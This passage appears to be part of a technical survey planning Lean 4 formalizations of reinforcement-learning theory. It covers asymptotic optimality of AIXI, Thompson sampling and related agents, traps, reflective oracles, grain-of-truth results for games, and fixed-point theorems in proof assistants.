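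The bad priors would fit in the separate counterexample library of *Formalized Algorithmic Information Theory in Lean 4* once that project defines policies and values. A third example in Leike's thesis, the Gödel prior, should wait. It concerns AIXItl, a computable approximation to AIXI that runs only programs whose claimed values have a formal proof. The example uses a universal machine for which no program can be verified in Peano arithmetic. Formalizing it would require a theory of provability inside Lean, including Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

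## Which agents learn to act optimally

AIXI maximizes expected reward under its own mixture, and a dogmatic prior can make that mixture a poor guide to the true environment. A more objective standard requires the gap between the agent's performance and that of the best possible policy in the true environment to disappear as the agent learns. AIXI fails this standard. Some agents that explore more meet it, but if the environment has traps, the extra exploration can lead them into one they can't recover from.

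### Asymptotic optimality and regret

Let V*(h) be the highest value that any policy has in the true environment after history h, and let V^π(h) be the value of the agent's policy π. The gap V*(h) − V^π(h) is never negative. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, call π strongly asymptotically optimal over a class of environments if, in each of them, the gap tends to 0 along the history that π produces there. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the average of the gaps over the first t steps tends to 0. A weakly optimal agent may keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as the fraction of time they take up tends to 0. If the policy or environment is random, each condition must hold with probability 1. Optimality in mean requires instead that the expected gap at step t tends to 0. Strong optimality implies the other two, neither of which implies the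 other.

A formal definition has to divide values by Γ_t, the discount that remains at step t. Otherwise all values shrink to 0 and every policy counts as optimal. The order of the quantifiers also matters, because a single policy has to work in every environment of the class. It is trivially true that each environment has some policy whose gap tends to 0.

The gap is measured from the current history, so once an agent is in a state that never gives reward, its gap is 0, since no policy could do better from there. Regret, which does count such losses, is the highest expected total reward, without discounting, that any policy can collect in m steps, minus what π collects. The usual goal is sublinear regret, where regret divided by m tends to 0. No agent achieves this in every environment. Leike repeats an example of Hutter's in which one button leads to reward 1 forever and the other to reward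 0 forever. The agent can't know which is which, so in one of the two possible environments its regret grows in proportion to m.

Many of the theorems depend on how far ahead the agent looks. The effective horizon H_t(ε) is the number of steps after which at most a fraction ε of the remaining discount is left. With geometric discounting, where the factors are 0.9, 0.81 and so on, the horizon is the same at every step. With γ_t = 1/(t(t+1)), H_t(0.01) is 99t, so the agent looks further ahead as t grows.

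### What every Bayesian agent learns

For any policy π, the mixture's estimate of π's value converges almost surely to the true value along the histories that π produces. Leike derives this from merging of opinions. The discounted reward divided by Γ_t lies between 0 and 1, so if two measures differ by at most δ on every event, the values they give differ by at most δ.

Solomonoff's bound gives a shorter proof that doesn't need the general merging theorem. Let d_t be the relative entropy between the true and the predicted distribution of the percept at step t. The expected sum of all d_t is at most ln(1/w), where w is the prior weight of the true environment. Let R_t be the expected sum of d_t and all later terms, given the history before step t. On average R_t never increases, so it is a nonnegative supermartingale and converges almost surely. Its expected value tends to 0, so its limit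 is 0. By the chain rule, R_t is also the relative entropy between the true and predicted distributions of the whole future under π, and Pinsker's inequality bounds the error in the value by √(R_t/2). This works for every discount function once the mixture is completed by adding an end state.

Nothing similar holds for actions that the agent never takes.

### Why AIXI stops exploring

A Bayesian agent explores as long as it expects to gain more reward by exploring than it gives up. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example with discount factor 0.9. One button always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 0 before an unknown step i and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the hypothesis that the second button always gives 0, and 1/(2(i+1)(i+2)) to each i = 0, 1, 2 and so on.

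At step 0, trying the second button once is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets no reward, the probability that the button never gives a reward rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most 102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103, or about 0.455, which is less than 0.5, so the agent never tries again. If the button starts giving rewards at step 101, the agent's value stays 1/2 below optimal forever. By the same calculation, one failure at step 9 or later is enough to end exploration.

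Hutter had conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal. Laurent Orseau refuted this by showing that no Bayes-optimal agent is asymptotically optimal over all computable environments. In Leike's version of the proof, the first button again gives reward 1/2 in an environment μ. Pressing the second button at step t starts a detour of H_t(1/t) steps without reward. Suppose the agent started infinitely many detours. At the start of each, its true value is at most 1/t, so by value convergence its own estimate tends to 0 as well. But always pressing the first button has value 1/2 in μ, and the weight of μ never falls below its prior weight w, because μ is deterministic and its predictions stay correct. The agent's estimate is therefore always at least w/2, which is a contradiction, so the agent starts no detours after some step t₀. Another environment agrees with μ up to t₀ and then gives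 reward 1 for the second button. There too, the agent never presses the second button after t₀, so it keeps getting 1/2 per step when it could get 1.

The printed proof cites the wrong inequality for the bound w/2, one that limits the mixture's optimal value from above. The w/2 bound follows from the linearity of value.

### Deterministic and random exploration

Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal over all deterministic computable environments if the discount function is computable. Suppose the action "up" gives reward 1/2, "down" gives 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. Taking three downs in a row reduces the agent's value to about 0.36 at most, so a strongly asymptotically optimal policy must stop doing this after some step T. Now suppose a second environment is identical except that, after T, the third down in a row and every further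 down give reward 1. The policy never takes three downs in a row after T, so it never receives this reward and its value stays at most 1/2, while always choosing down has value 0.81.

The argument fails for random policies, because they can try three downs infinitely often with a probability that tends to 0. The Lean theorem therefore has to be stated for policies that are functions from histories to actions. It is false for policies defined as Markov kernels, at least with geometric discounting.

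Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, constructed the random policy that refutes it, an agent called Inq. Most of the time Inq takes the best action under its mixture. Occasionally it takes a step of an "expedition", an m-step plan that maximizes expected information gain. This gain is measured by the relative entropy between the agent's weights after and before the plan. The probability of taking such a step is proportional to the expected gain, but capped at 1/(m²(m+1)) so that the probabilities for all lengths and starting times add up to at most 1.

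If the prior has finite entropy, Inq can expect to gain only a finite amount of information in total. If an expedition stayed informative, Inq would complete it again and again and gain more than that amount. So the expected information gain of every expedition tends to 0, and so does the probability of exploring. Since even the most informative plans would then yield almost no information, the mixture correctly predicts the results of every plan of a given length, and the best plan under the mixture is nearly the best one in reality.

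This proof requires a bounded effective horizon, which geometric discounting provides. Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal over all computable environments. They use weights proportional to 2^(−(1+ε)K(ν)) to get finite entropy. The simpler weights 1/((p+1)(p+2)) also have finite entropy.

One step of the printed proof needs repair. The probability of exploring tends to 0 along almost every history, but Inq's value at step t averages over many possible continuations, so the proof requires that the expected amount of exploration over the next m steps, given the history, tends to 0. This follows from a version of dominated convergence for conditional expectations.

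No computable agent is even weakly optimal. If its policy is deterministic, some environment rewards only deviations from that policy, as in the proof that AIXI isn't computable. Cohen and colleagues note that a simple modification extends this argument to random policies. With the discount function 1/(t(t+1)), Lattimore and Hutter show that no deterministic policy is weakly optimal, computable or not, because exploring for a whole effective horizon then takes up a fixed fraction of the agent's life.

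### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, explores without measuring information. The agent draws an environment at random according to its current weights, follows that environment's optimal policy for one effective horizon H_t(ε_t), where ε_t tends to 0, and then draws again. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) prove in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* that this agent is asymptotically optimal in mean over any countable class of environments that contains the true one, with no further condition on the discount function.

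The idea is easiest to see in deterministic environments. If the agent draws an environment that promises too much, following its policy brings less reward than promised and refutes it. If an environment promises too little, the agent refutes it by drawing one with a better policy. In random environments bad luck can look like a refutation, so the proof uses martingales. The weights converge, and the true environment μ keeps a positive weight. Any other environment ρ that keeps a positive weight has a lasting chance of being drawn, so its optimal policy π_ρ is part of the agent's own behavior, where the predictions converge. Eventually μ and ρ nearly agree about the values of both π_μ and π_ρ. For any β > 0, this gives

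V_μ(π_μ) ≤ V_ρ(π_μ) + 3β ≤ V_ρ(π_ρ) + 3β ≤ V_μ(π_ρ) + 6β,

where the middle step holds because π_ρ is optimal in ρ.

Two points in the printed proof would cause trouble in Lean. The first is the choice of a single constant that the weight of μ always exceeds, because the lowest weight μ reaches depends on the history. A maximal inequality for supermartingales helps here, since it shows that the probability of the weight ever falling below a fraction c of its initial value is at most c. If μ starts with weight 0.01, the probability that its weight ever falls below 0.0001 is at most 1%.

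Second, the proof uses a lower bound on the chance of following each policy π_ρ at every step between two draws. The bound is correct at the steps where the agent draws. Between draws, the agent's actions may already have revealed that it drew a different environment, and then this chance is 0. These steps need a separate argument, which matters because the regret theorem below uses optimality in mean at every step.

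Thompson sampling isn't strongly optimal, because it follows each sampled policy for too long. Leike and colleagues describe an environment where the agent repeatedly tries an unrewarded two-step path. After the first step it would do better to turn back, but it keeps following the policy it sampled. With discount factor 0.9, it loses at least 0.045 in value each time, and this happens infinitely often. They leave open whether Thompson sampling is weakly optimal, but both papers by Cohen, Catt and Hutter cite their paper for the claim that it is.

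Leike and colleagues also show when optimality in mean implies sublinear regret. The main condition is recoverability. If an agent follows any policy, however bad, for t − 1 steps and then switches to the optimal one, its expected value from then on must approach, as t grows, what it would have been had the agent acted optimally from the start. The discount factors must also be positive and decreasing, and the effective horizon must grow more slowly than t.

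With geometric discounting, recoverability is a very strong condition. At discount factor 0.9, an agent that needs ten steps without reward to undo a mistake loses 65% of the value, no matter how late the mistake happens. With γ_t = e^(−√t)/√t, where the horizon grows roughly like √t, the agent loses about 0.5% over the same ten steps at step 1,000,000.

### An environment with a trap

Suppose a machine has a green button that gives a reward of 1/2 and a red button that gives a reward of 0. Each press of red breaks the machine with probability 1/10, after which all rewards are 0. The best policy is never to press red. But for each k, the agent also considers an environment that is the same up to step k. After that, if the machine still works, the next press of red gives a reward of 1 at that step and every later one.

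One agent presses red with probability 1/t at step t and green otherwise. It presses red infinitely often, so it finds the permanent reward if there is one and the machine survives long enough. If there is none, its gap still tends to 0, because it presses red more and more rarely. It is strongly asymptotically optimal over this class. In the true environment, the machine still works after a million steps with probability only 24%, and the agent has collected about 131,000 on average, while always pressing green would have earned 500,000. The probability that the machine still works tends to 0, so the agent's regret is linear.

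A more careful agent presses red with probability 1/t² at step t. The machine then survives forever with probability 84%. But if red starts to give the permanent reward after step 100, then with probability about 84% the machine still works at that point and the agent never presses red again. Its gap then stays at 1/2, so this agent isn't asymptotically optimal.

Thompson sampling ends up like the first agent. While the agent doesn't press red, the environments in which red has recently become valuable keep their weight, so the agent eventually draws one of them and presses red.

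Cohen and colleagues prove that strong optimality over all computable environments always leads to this outcome, provided no policy in the true environment has a value approaching 1. Suppose a strongly optimal agent pressed red only n times although the machine kept working. Consider another computable environment that is identical until press number n + 1 and then gives reward 1 forever. The agent never makes that press, so it behaves the same way in both environments. In the second, it could get a value of 1 at every later step by pressing red, but its actual value stays well below that. This contradicts the assumption that it is strongly optimal. The same argument applies to any computable plan of fixed length, started from any recurring kind of situation that a program can recognize.

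If each attempt triggers the trap with probability at least ε, the agent avoids it through n attempts with probability at most (1 − ε)^n. So with probability 1, the agent either triggers the trap or eventually becomes unable to reach it. When the trap is the agent's destruction, Cohen and colleagues call an agent that can no longer reach it "incapacitated", because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its power to act before it became unable to destroy itself. They prove a similar theorem for weakly optimal agents, about traps that stay accessible for a positive fraction of the time.

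A formal proof has to fill two gaps. The first is that a random agent's value in the altered environment includes the chance that it will press red later, which could be high even along a history in which it never does. Lévy's zero-one law fills this gap by showing that this chance tends to 0 along almost every such history.

The other gap concerns traps that take several steps. Suppose the first press turns on a light that is red or yellow with equal probability, and a second press is fatal only if the light is red. An agent that presses again only when the light is yellow completes the two-press plan infinitely often and survives. Counting completed plans therefore doesn't prove the theorem. Applying the lemma one step at a time, here to the situation "the light is red", closes the gap. This works in general at least when a program can compute whether a finite history has already triggered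 the trap.

Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when the risk is too high. They propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor choose the action. If Mentee's horizon is bounded, it eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers to the mentor tends to 0. This guarantee is weaker than asymptotic optimality, and it protects the agent from traps only as far as the mentor avoids them.

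### What the formal proofs need

| Result | Policies | Condition on discounting | Main tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value convergence | All | None | Relative entropy, supermartingales |
| AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal | Bayes-optimal | Computable | Value convergence, effective horizon |
| No strongly optimal policy | Deterministic | Computable | Effective horizon, one altered environment |
| Thompson sampling | Random, with memory | None | Posterior martingales, maximal inequality |
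| Inq | Random | Bounded horizon | Finite entropy, posterior martingales |
| Trap theorem | Strongly optimal | None | Stopping times, zero-one law |

A stopping time is a random time that the agent can recognize when it arrives, such as the time of its tenth attempt. Thompson sampling doesn't need stopping times, because its schedule of draws depends only on the time step t. However, its next action depends on the environment it last drew, which the history doesn't record. In Lean, one can either add the draw to the history or calculate the distribution of the next action given the actions since the last draw.

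The posterior martingales also need care. According to the paper on Inq, the reciprocal of the true environment's posterior weight is a martingale under that environment. It is only a supermartingale if the true environment rules out a percept that the mixture allows, but that is enough for the proof. The first three results in the table are the best ones to machine-check first because they need no random exploration.

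### The checked convergence proofs

Shangtong Zhang's *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* already proves in Lean that two classic learning algorithms, Q-learning and linear temporal-difference learning, converge. Q-learning estimates, for each state and action, the value of taking that action and behaving optimally afterwards. After every step, it moves one estimate a little towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Linear temporal-difference learning estimates the value of a fixed policy as a weighted sum of features of the state.

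Zhang proves that both algorithms converge almost surely under these assumptions:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and the transition probabilities never change.
- A fixed policy generates the data.
- The resulting Markov chain can get from anywhere to anywhere else and has no fixed period. For Q-learning, this chain consists of pairs of a state and an action.
- The step size at time t is 1/(t+2)^ν, with ν between 2/3 and 1.
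- For temporal-difference learning, no feature is a linear combination of the others.

The proof shows that the squared distance from the correct answer shrinks on average at each step, apart from a small error. A special case of the Robbins–Siegmund theorem then implies that this distance converges to 0. Consecutive samples from a Markov chain depend on each other, so Zhang groups the steps into blocks long enough that the chain's state becomes nearly independent of where it started.

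A trap violates the third assumption. In the machine example, a policy that presses each button half the time breaks the machine after 20 steps on average. After that, Q-learning never updates its estimates for the working machine, so they depend only on the first few presses. The environments where red becomes valuable after step k also violate the first assumption unless the state records the time, in which case no state ever recurs.

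The theorem shows that the estimates become correct under a fixed policy, which may choose bad actions forever. Even without traps, this does not establish asymptotic optimality, which concerns the actions themselves and so requires the policy to change as the agent learns. Zhang expects algorithms with changing policies to require major changes to the framework.

About 1,000 of the project's roughly 10,000 lines go to proving a formula for one conditional expectation that most papers would use without comment. The agents in this section depend on conditional expectations throughout, but many of these expectations cover only the next step, whose distribution follows directly from the policy and environment kernels.

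## Reflective oracles and fixed-point theorems

The learning guarantees for agents assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. For AIXI, this assumption fails if the environment contains another AIXI. Suppose two AIXI agents interact, and each one's percepts show the other's actions. The first agent's environment always produces a next percept, so it is a probability measure. Every measure among AIXI's hypotheses is computable, but the second agent's policy isn't, so in general neither agent has the other among its hypotheses.

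### The grain-of-truth problem

In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that Bayesian players in an infinitely repeated game eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. The proof assumes that each player knows its own payoffs and has beliefs that contain a grain of truth, meaning that they give positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs over that class.

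Small classes of strategies that contain a best response to any belief over the class are easy to find. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which strategy number t cooperates until step t or until the opponent defects, and defects from then on. The class loses this property if we add tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move.

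More computing power doesn't by itself let a machine predict others as powerful as itself. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) point out that a machine with a halting oracle can predict ordinary machines but not, in general, other machines with a halting oracle. They solve this with an oracle that answers questions about machines that use the same oracle, and sometimes answers at random.

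### What a reflective oracle answers

A query consists of a machine T, an input x and a rational threshold p between 0 and 1. T may flip coins and consult the oracle O. Roughly, the query asks whether T outputs 1 on x with probability greater than p. Let λ(1) and λ(0) be the probabilities that T, running with O on x, outputs 1 and 0. They may sum to less than 1, because T may run forever. O is reflective if, for every query,

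- λ(1) > p implies that O answers 1 with certainty, and
- λ(0) > 1 − p implies that O answers 0 with certainty.

In all other cases O may give either answer, or choose between them at random. For example, if T outputs 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.5, O must answer 1 for thresholds below 0.3 and 0 for thresholds above 0.5, but may give either answer for thresholds from 0.3 to 0.5.

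*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, which requires a single cut-off q, between 0.3 and 0.5 in this example. O must answer 1 when p is below q and 0 when p is above q, and may randomize only when p equals q. A program can then find q to any accuracy by binary search. If we treat q as the probability that T outputs 1, the oracle turns T into a proper probability distribution by dividing the missing 0.2 between the two outputs. With more than two output symbols, each symbol has its own cut-off, and the cut-offs must sum to 1.

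In the paper's main text, this definition correctly requires the cut-off for a symbol to be at most 1 minus the probability that T outputs one of the other valid symbols. An appendix restates the definition but subtracts the probability that T outputs anything else, including invalid symbols. That form would be wrong in Lean, because a machine that always prints an invalid symbol would force every cut-off to be 0, so no reflective oracle could exist.

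The standard test case is a machine T that queries the oracle about its own output with threshold 1/2 and then outputs the opposite of the answer. T can contain its own code by Kleene's recursion theorem. Let a be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so that T outputs 1 with probability 1 − a. If 1 − a were above 1/2, the oracle would have to answer 1 with certainty, so 1 − a would be 0, a contradiction. If 1 − a were below 1/2, the oracle would have to answer 0 with certainty, so 1 − a would be 1, also a contradiction. This leaves only a = 1/2, which violates neither condition. With a threshold of 0.7, the same reasoning gives a = 0.3.

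### Why reflective oracles exist

For one machine, we can solve for the answer by hand. The general proof has to find consistent answers for all machines at once. Wyeth and colleagues do this with two families of unknown numbers. A configuration c is a machine together with the current contents of its tapes, including the input. For binary outputs, let e(c) stand for the completed probability that c ends by outputting 1, and let o(c, p) be the probability that the oracle answers 1 to a query about c with threshold p. Given any guess for all these numbers, we compute new values of e by looking one step ahead:

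| Next step from c | New value of e(c) |
|---|---|
| Output 1 | 1 |
| Output 0 | 0 |
| Move to d | e(d) |
| Flip a coin, then move to d₁ or d₀ | ½ e(d₁) + ½ e(d₀) |
| Ask (b, p), then move to d₁ or d₀ | o(b, p) e(d₁) + (1 − o(b, p)) e(d₀) |

The new value of o(c, p) is 1 if e(c) > p and 0 if e(c) < p. If e(c) = p, it can be any number from 0 to 1.

A fixed point is a guess e that is among the new values the rules allow for it. Induction on n shows that e(c) is then at least the probability that c outputs 1 within n steps, and 1 − e(c) is at least the probability that it outputs 0 within n steps. So e(c) can serve as the cut-off, which gives a reflective oracle. For a machine that loops forever, the rules require only that e have the same value throughout the loop, and don't determine what that value is.

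Because the last rule can allow many values, the map takes a point to a set of points. Kakutani's theorem covers such maps on a compact convex set if each point's set of values is nonempty, closed and convex, and the map has a closed graph. A closed graph means that if a sequence of guesses converges, and allowed new values for them converge too, then the limit of the values is allowed for the limit of the guesses. This holds here because if e(c) > p in the limit, then e(c) > p from some point on, so the new values of o(c, p) are eventually all 1. There are infinitely many unknowns, so the proof uses Ky Fan's extension of Kakutani's theorem to infinite dimensions. The space of guesses is a product of closed intervals, which is compact by Tychonoff's theorem.

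A formalization can avoid set-valued maps with a trick like the one in Nash's proof that equilibria exist. Replace the last rule with

new o(c, p) = o(c, p) + e(c) − p, cut off below at 0 and above at 1.

This is an ordinary continuous function. If e(c) > p, the rule adds a positive number to o(c, p), so o(c, p) stays unchanged only if it is already 1. If e(c) < p, it must already be 0 by the same argument. The fixed points are therefore the same as before.

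Brouwer's theorem is now enough. It says that every continuous map from a finite-dimensional compact convex set to itself has a fixed point. We list the unknowns and, for each n, set every unknown after the first n to 1/2. We then apply Brouwer's theorem to the first n, whose possible values form an n-dimensional cube. By compactness, some subsequence of these solutions converges in every coordinate. Each rule involves at most three unknowns, so the solutions satisfy it exactly once n is large enough, and by continuity the limit satisfies it too.

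Fallenstein and colleagues give a more elementary proof for a finite set of n queries whose machines make only queries from the set, at most B times each. They build a game with n(2B + 1) players, each with two actions, whose Nash equilibria give reflective answers. The game needs more than one player per query because a player's expected payoff depends only linearly on each other player's mixing probability. If the oracle answers 1 to a query with probability a, a machine that makes that query twice and outputs 1 only if both answers are 1 will output 1 with probability a², which is not linear in a. The extra players act as independent copies of the query's player, so each answer can come from a different player.

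Proving that reflective oracles exist probably requires some fixed-point theorem. *Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem* shows that every continuous function is computable relative to a suitable extra oracle, then derives Brouwer's theorem from the existence of reflective oracles.

### Finding one in the limit

The fixed-point proof doesn't give a way to calculate the oracle's answers, but Leike and colleagues show that at least one reflective oracle is limit computable. Their program searches finite tables. A table at level k gives each of the first k queries an answer probability that is a multiple of 2^(−k), and machines run with the table for at most k steps. When a machine makes a query whose entry is a, it receives 1 with probability a − 2^(−k−1) and 0 with probability 1 − a − 2^(−k−1), and otherwise stops without output. Because of this small loss, if the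 table is a rounded version of a reflective oracle, the machine's output probabilities never exceed those it would have with the oracle itself.

A program can check in finite time whether a table of answers to k queries satisfies the reflection conditions for those queries. If the table passes, the program looks for a passing table at level k + 1 whose answers to the same queries differ from the old ones by at most 2^(−k−1), and it backtracks if there is none. The search can't run out of options, because rounding the answers of a reflective oracle gives tables that pass at every level. Each level has only finitely many tables, so the program changes its choice at each level finitely often, and the final choices converge to a reflective oracle.

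The printed constants don't quite work. The proof requires that a machine's output probabilities never fall from one level to the next, but with these constants they can. If an entry is 1/2 at level 3 and 7/16 at level 4, which the rules allow, the probability of receiving a 1 falls from 7/16 to 13/32. Doubling the loss on each side from 2^(−k−1) to 2^(−k) fixes this, and it also covers the distance between a table and the final limit, which can be as large as 2^(−k). Probabilities that would come out negative, as for an entry of 0, have to be set to 0.

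Although the paper calls this proof constructive, the proof relies on the earlier existence theorem to show that the search never runs out of tables. A formalization of this proof therefore still needs the fixed-point theorem first.

The paper also proves that no limit-computable reflective oracle lets a machine decide halting with certainty, since that machine could then work out the oracle's answer about itself and do the opposite. But some other reflective oracles do decide halting. If a machine never outputs anything, the oracle may give any answer about it, so the oracle's answer about that machine on input n can record whether program n halts. Wyeth and colleagues show that any such choice of answers extends to a full reflective oracle.

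### Bayesian agents with a grain of truth

Given a reflective oracle O, let the hypotheses be all environments that oracle machines define, after O has completed them to probability measures. A program can list these environments by listing the machines. Unlike the list of semimeasures, this list needs no repair, because completion turns every machine into a valid hypothesis.

This does not contradict the diagonal argument against a universal computable measure. A machine with O can also try to build a sequence of bits to which the mixture assigns low probability, but when the two bits are about equally likely, its choice may depend on the oracle's random answers. The machine then no longer produces the one particular sequence needed for a contradiction.

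The Bayesian mixture also belongs to the class. Showing this takes some care when the weights are lower semicomputable, because updating them involves division, which doesn't preserve lower semicomputability. The solution is to use a machine that has access to its own code and queries the oracle for its own completed probability of the past. This isn't circular, because the machine queries the oracle only about shorter histories. Induction over time then shows that the completed mixture dominates every member of the class.

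The oracle also settles ties between actions, which put AIXI's policy so high in the arithmetical hierarchy. To choose between actions 1 and 0, with optimal values V₁ and V₀ between 0 and 1, the agent builds a machine that outputs 1 with probability (V₁ − V₀ + 1)/2 and asks the oracle whether this probability exceeds 1/2. If V₁ = 0.6 and V₀ = 0.8, the probability is 0.4, so the oracle answers 0 and the agent takes action 0, which has the higher value. In a tie the oracle may answer randomly, which does no harm because the values are equal. The resulting policy is an oracle machine, so an environment that contains one or more such agents is still in every agent's class of environments.

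A formal library would need a separate definition of environments for this class. The machines in this class sample the next symbol, so the probabilities of single percepts are lower semicomputable before completion, a condition that AIXI's class doesn't require. Completed environments always produce a percept, so the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem applies to them without an added end state.

### Known and unknown games

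If all players know each other's strategies, each player has a policy that is optimal against the others' policies and computable with the oracle. These policies are optimal even after histories that never occur, so they form a subgame perfect equilibrium.

Kalai and Lehrer studied players who know the game but not each other's strategies. The 2016 paper says that their theorem applies. Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of that paper's three authors, found that it neither constructed the required class of strategies nor proved the claim, and that it wrongly required players to know that the others are Bayesian. They supply the missing construction and prove that play in a computable repeated game comes to resemble that of an approximate Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, players who care almost only about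 the present end up choosing nearly at random. This happens even though a Bayesian never needs to randomize, because the deterministic best responses typically lie outside the class and the strategies inside it let the oracle break ties.

If the players don't know the game either, a grain of truth isn't enough. Leike and colleagues give two players of matching pennies dogmatic priors that make one repeat heads, heads, tails forever and the other always choose heads. The second player wins only a third of the time and could win twice as often by always choosing tails, but its prior keeps it from trying.

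Thompson sampling avoids this problem. If every player uses it over the class of oracle environments, then for every ε > 0 the probability that a given player's policy is within ε of the best response tends to 1. This holds for any computable game, repeated or not, with limit-computable policies, and the players don't need to know at the start that the others exist. The theorem follows quickly from the asymptotic optimality of Thompson sampling, so a formal version would need the same repairs as that proof. The theorem doesn't cover histories that never occur, since the players don't learn what would have happened there.

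The prior's weights must also sum to exactly 1. The weights 2^(−K) sum to less than 1. The 2016 paper calls this shortfall unimportant, but Wyeth and colleagues point out that an agent drawing an environment from such weights may draw nothing and get stuck. The weights 1/((p+1)(p+2)) avoid this problem.

Earlier impossibility results had suggested that no rich class of strategies could work. John Nachbar's assumes that for every random strategy in the class there is a deterministic one whose actions the random strategy always takes with at least some fixed probability. The oracle class contains a counterexample, a strategy that at step t does the opposite of what machine number t would do. Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed that convergence fails for almost every small random change to the payoffs of matching pennies, because a rational player randomizes only between options of exactly equal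 value. Wyeth and colleagues reply that a countable class can't contain arbitrary real payoffs, and that the oracle's freedom in completing machines can make two values exactly equal. The first reply also substantially limits their result, since a payoff drawn at random from an interval is almost surely not computable.

All the players must also share one reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for people in general, but suggest it may be more plausible for members of one culture or for parts of a single mind.

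### Agents that predict themselves

An agent that uses the same oracle for its beliefs about itself raises fewer doubts. Self-AIXI, which Catt, Hutter and others proposed in 2023, predicts its future actions with a mixture over policies instead of planning them, and picks the action that looks best given that prediction. Their convergence argument assumed that the agent's own policy is in the mixture, but they gave no class for which this is true. Wyeth and colleagues prove that it is true for the oracle class, but leave open a further condition on how the agent behaves off its usual path.

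*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues at Google and elsewhere, goes further by modeling agents that predict their own actions and percepts together. Their hypotheses are universes that include the agent, and reflective oracles again ensure that the true universe is among them. An agent's own action can then be evidence about what similar agents will do.

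Suppose two copies of an agent play a prisoner's dilemma once. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent that treats the other's action as independent of its own has a higher expected score if it defects, whatever it expects the other to do. If it instead believes that the other will match its action with probability 0.9, its expected score is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 for cooperating and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 for defecting. Meulemans and colleagues show that a simplicity prior favors such beliefs, because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents.

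Such agents provably converge to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", where each policy is approximately the best response to the agent's own beliefs. Those beliefs include how its actions correlate with the actions of others, and an agent that never defects gets little evidence about what would happen if it did. A Lean formalization of these agents can't reuse the environment type that takes actions as inputs, so the theorem about dogmatic priors would need a new proof for them.

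### Which fixed-point theorems proof assistants have

| Theorem | Maps and spaces | Formal proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Brouwer | Continuous functions, finite dimension | HOL Light, Isabelle, Coq; Lean outside Mathlib |
| Kakutani | Set-valued maps, finite dimension | Stated in Lean, missing from Mathlib |
| Schauder | Continuous functions, Banach spaces | Four AI proofs in Lean, outside Mathlib |
| Kakutani–Fan | Set-valued maps, locally convex spaces | Apparently none |

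John Harrison proved Brouwer's theorem in HOL Light, and *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014) reproduces his formal statement. Isabelle's *Brouwer Fixpoint* is Robert Himmelmann's translation of that proof. Lean has had proofs for years, but not in its main library, Mathlib. In *Brouwer's theorem*, metakuntyyy (2024), a forum user who wanted the theorem for game theory, proposed porting a Lean 3 proof that uses homology. According to *Brouwer fixed-point theorem*, a problem page in a Lean benchmark for AI provers, Mathlib contains only Banach's weaker theorem, about maps that shrink distances.

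For reflective oracles, the most useful Lean proof of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem is in Lyu and Li's *Formalizing Scarf, Brouwer, and Nash in Lean* (2026). It takes 4,768 lines and uses finite combinatorics instead of homology. Let f be a continuous map from a simplex to itself, where the simplex is the set of points with n nonnegative coordinates that sum to 1. The proof takes the grid of points in the simplex whose coordinates are multiples of 1/l, and labels each one with a coordinate that f doesn't decrease. A theorem of Herbert Scarf then gives a small group of grid points whose labels are exactly some set C. Within the group, each coordinate varies by less than 2(n + 1)/l, and coordinates outside C are below (n + 1)/l. Both bounds go to 0 as l grows, so a subsequence of the groups with the same C shrinks to a point z. The coordinates of z outside C are 0, so f can't decrease them,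 and by continuity f doesn't decrease those in C either. Since the coordinates of z and of f(z) both sum to 1, f(z) = z.

Lyu and Li extend this to products of simplices, the form that the finite step of the oracle proof requires. An interval is a simplex with two coordinates, so a cube is a product of simplices. Larger output alphabets need larger simplices. Lyu and Li also prove that every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, and the elementary proof for finite sets of queries could start from that result.

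The infinite-dimensional case is easier than it looks. Lean's *Schauder fixed-point theorem* lists four AI systems that proved the theorem between 26 May and 1 June 2026. The theorem applies directly to the single-valued version of the oracle map once the unknowns are rescaled to fit in a Banach space, for example by multiplying the i-th unknown by 2^(−i). But the benchmark behind these proofs, run by Lean, tests only whether a proof is correct, not whether its code is readable or reusable, so someone would have to clean up a proof before building on it. Using Brouwer's theorem plus compactness is probably shorter, because Mathlib already has Tychonoff's theorem.

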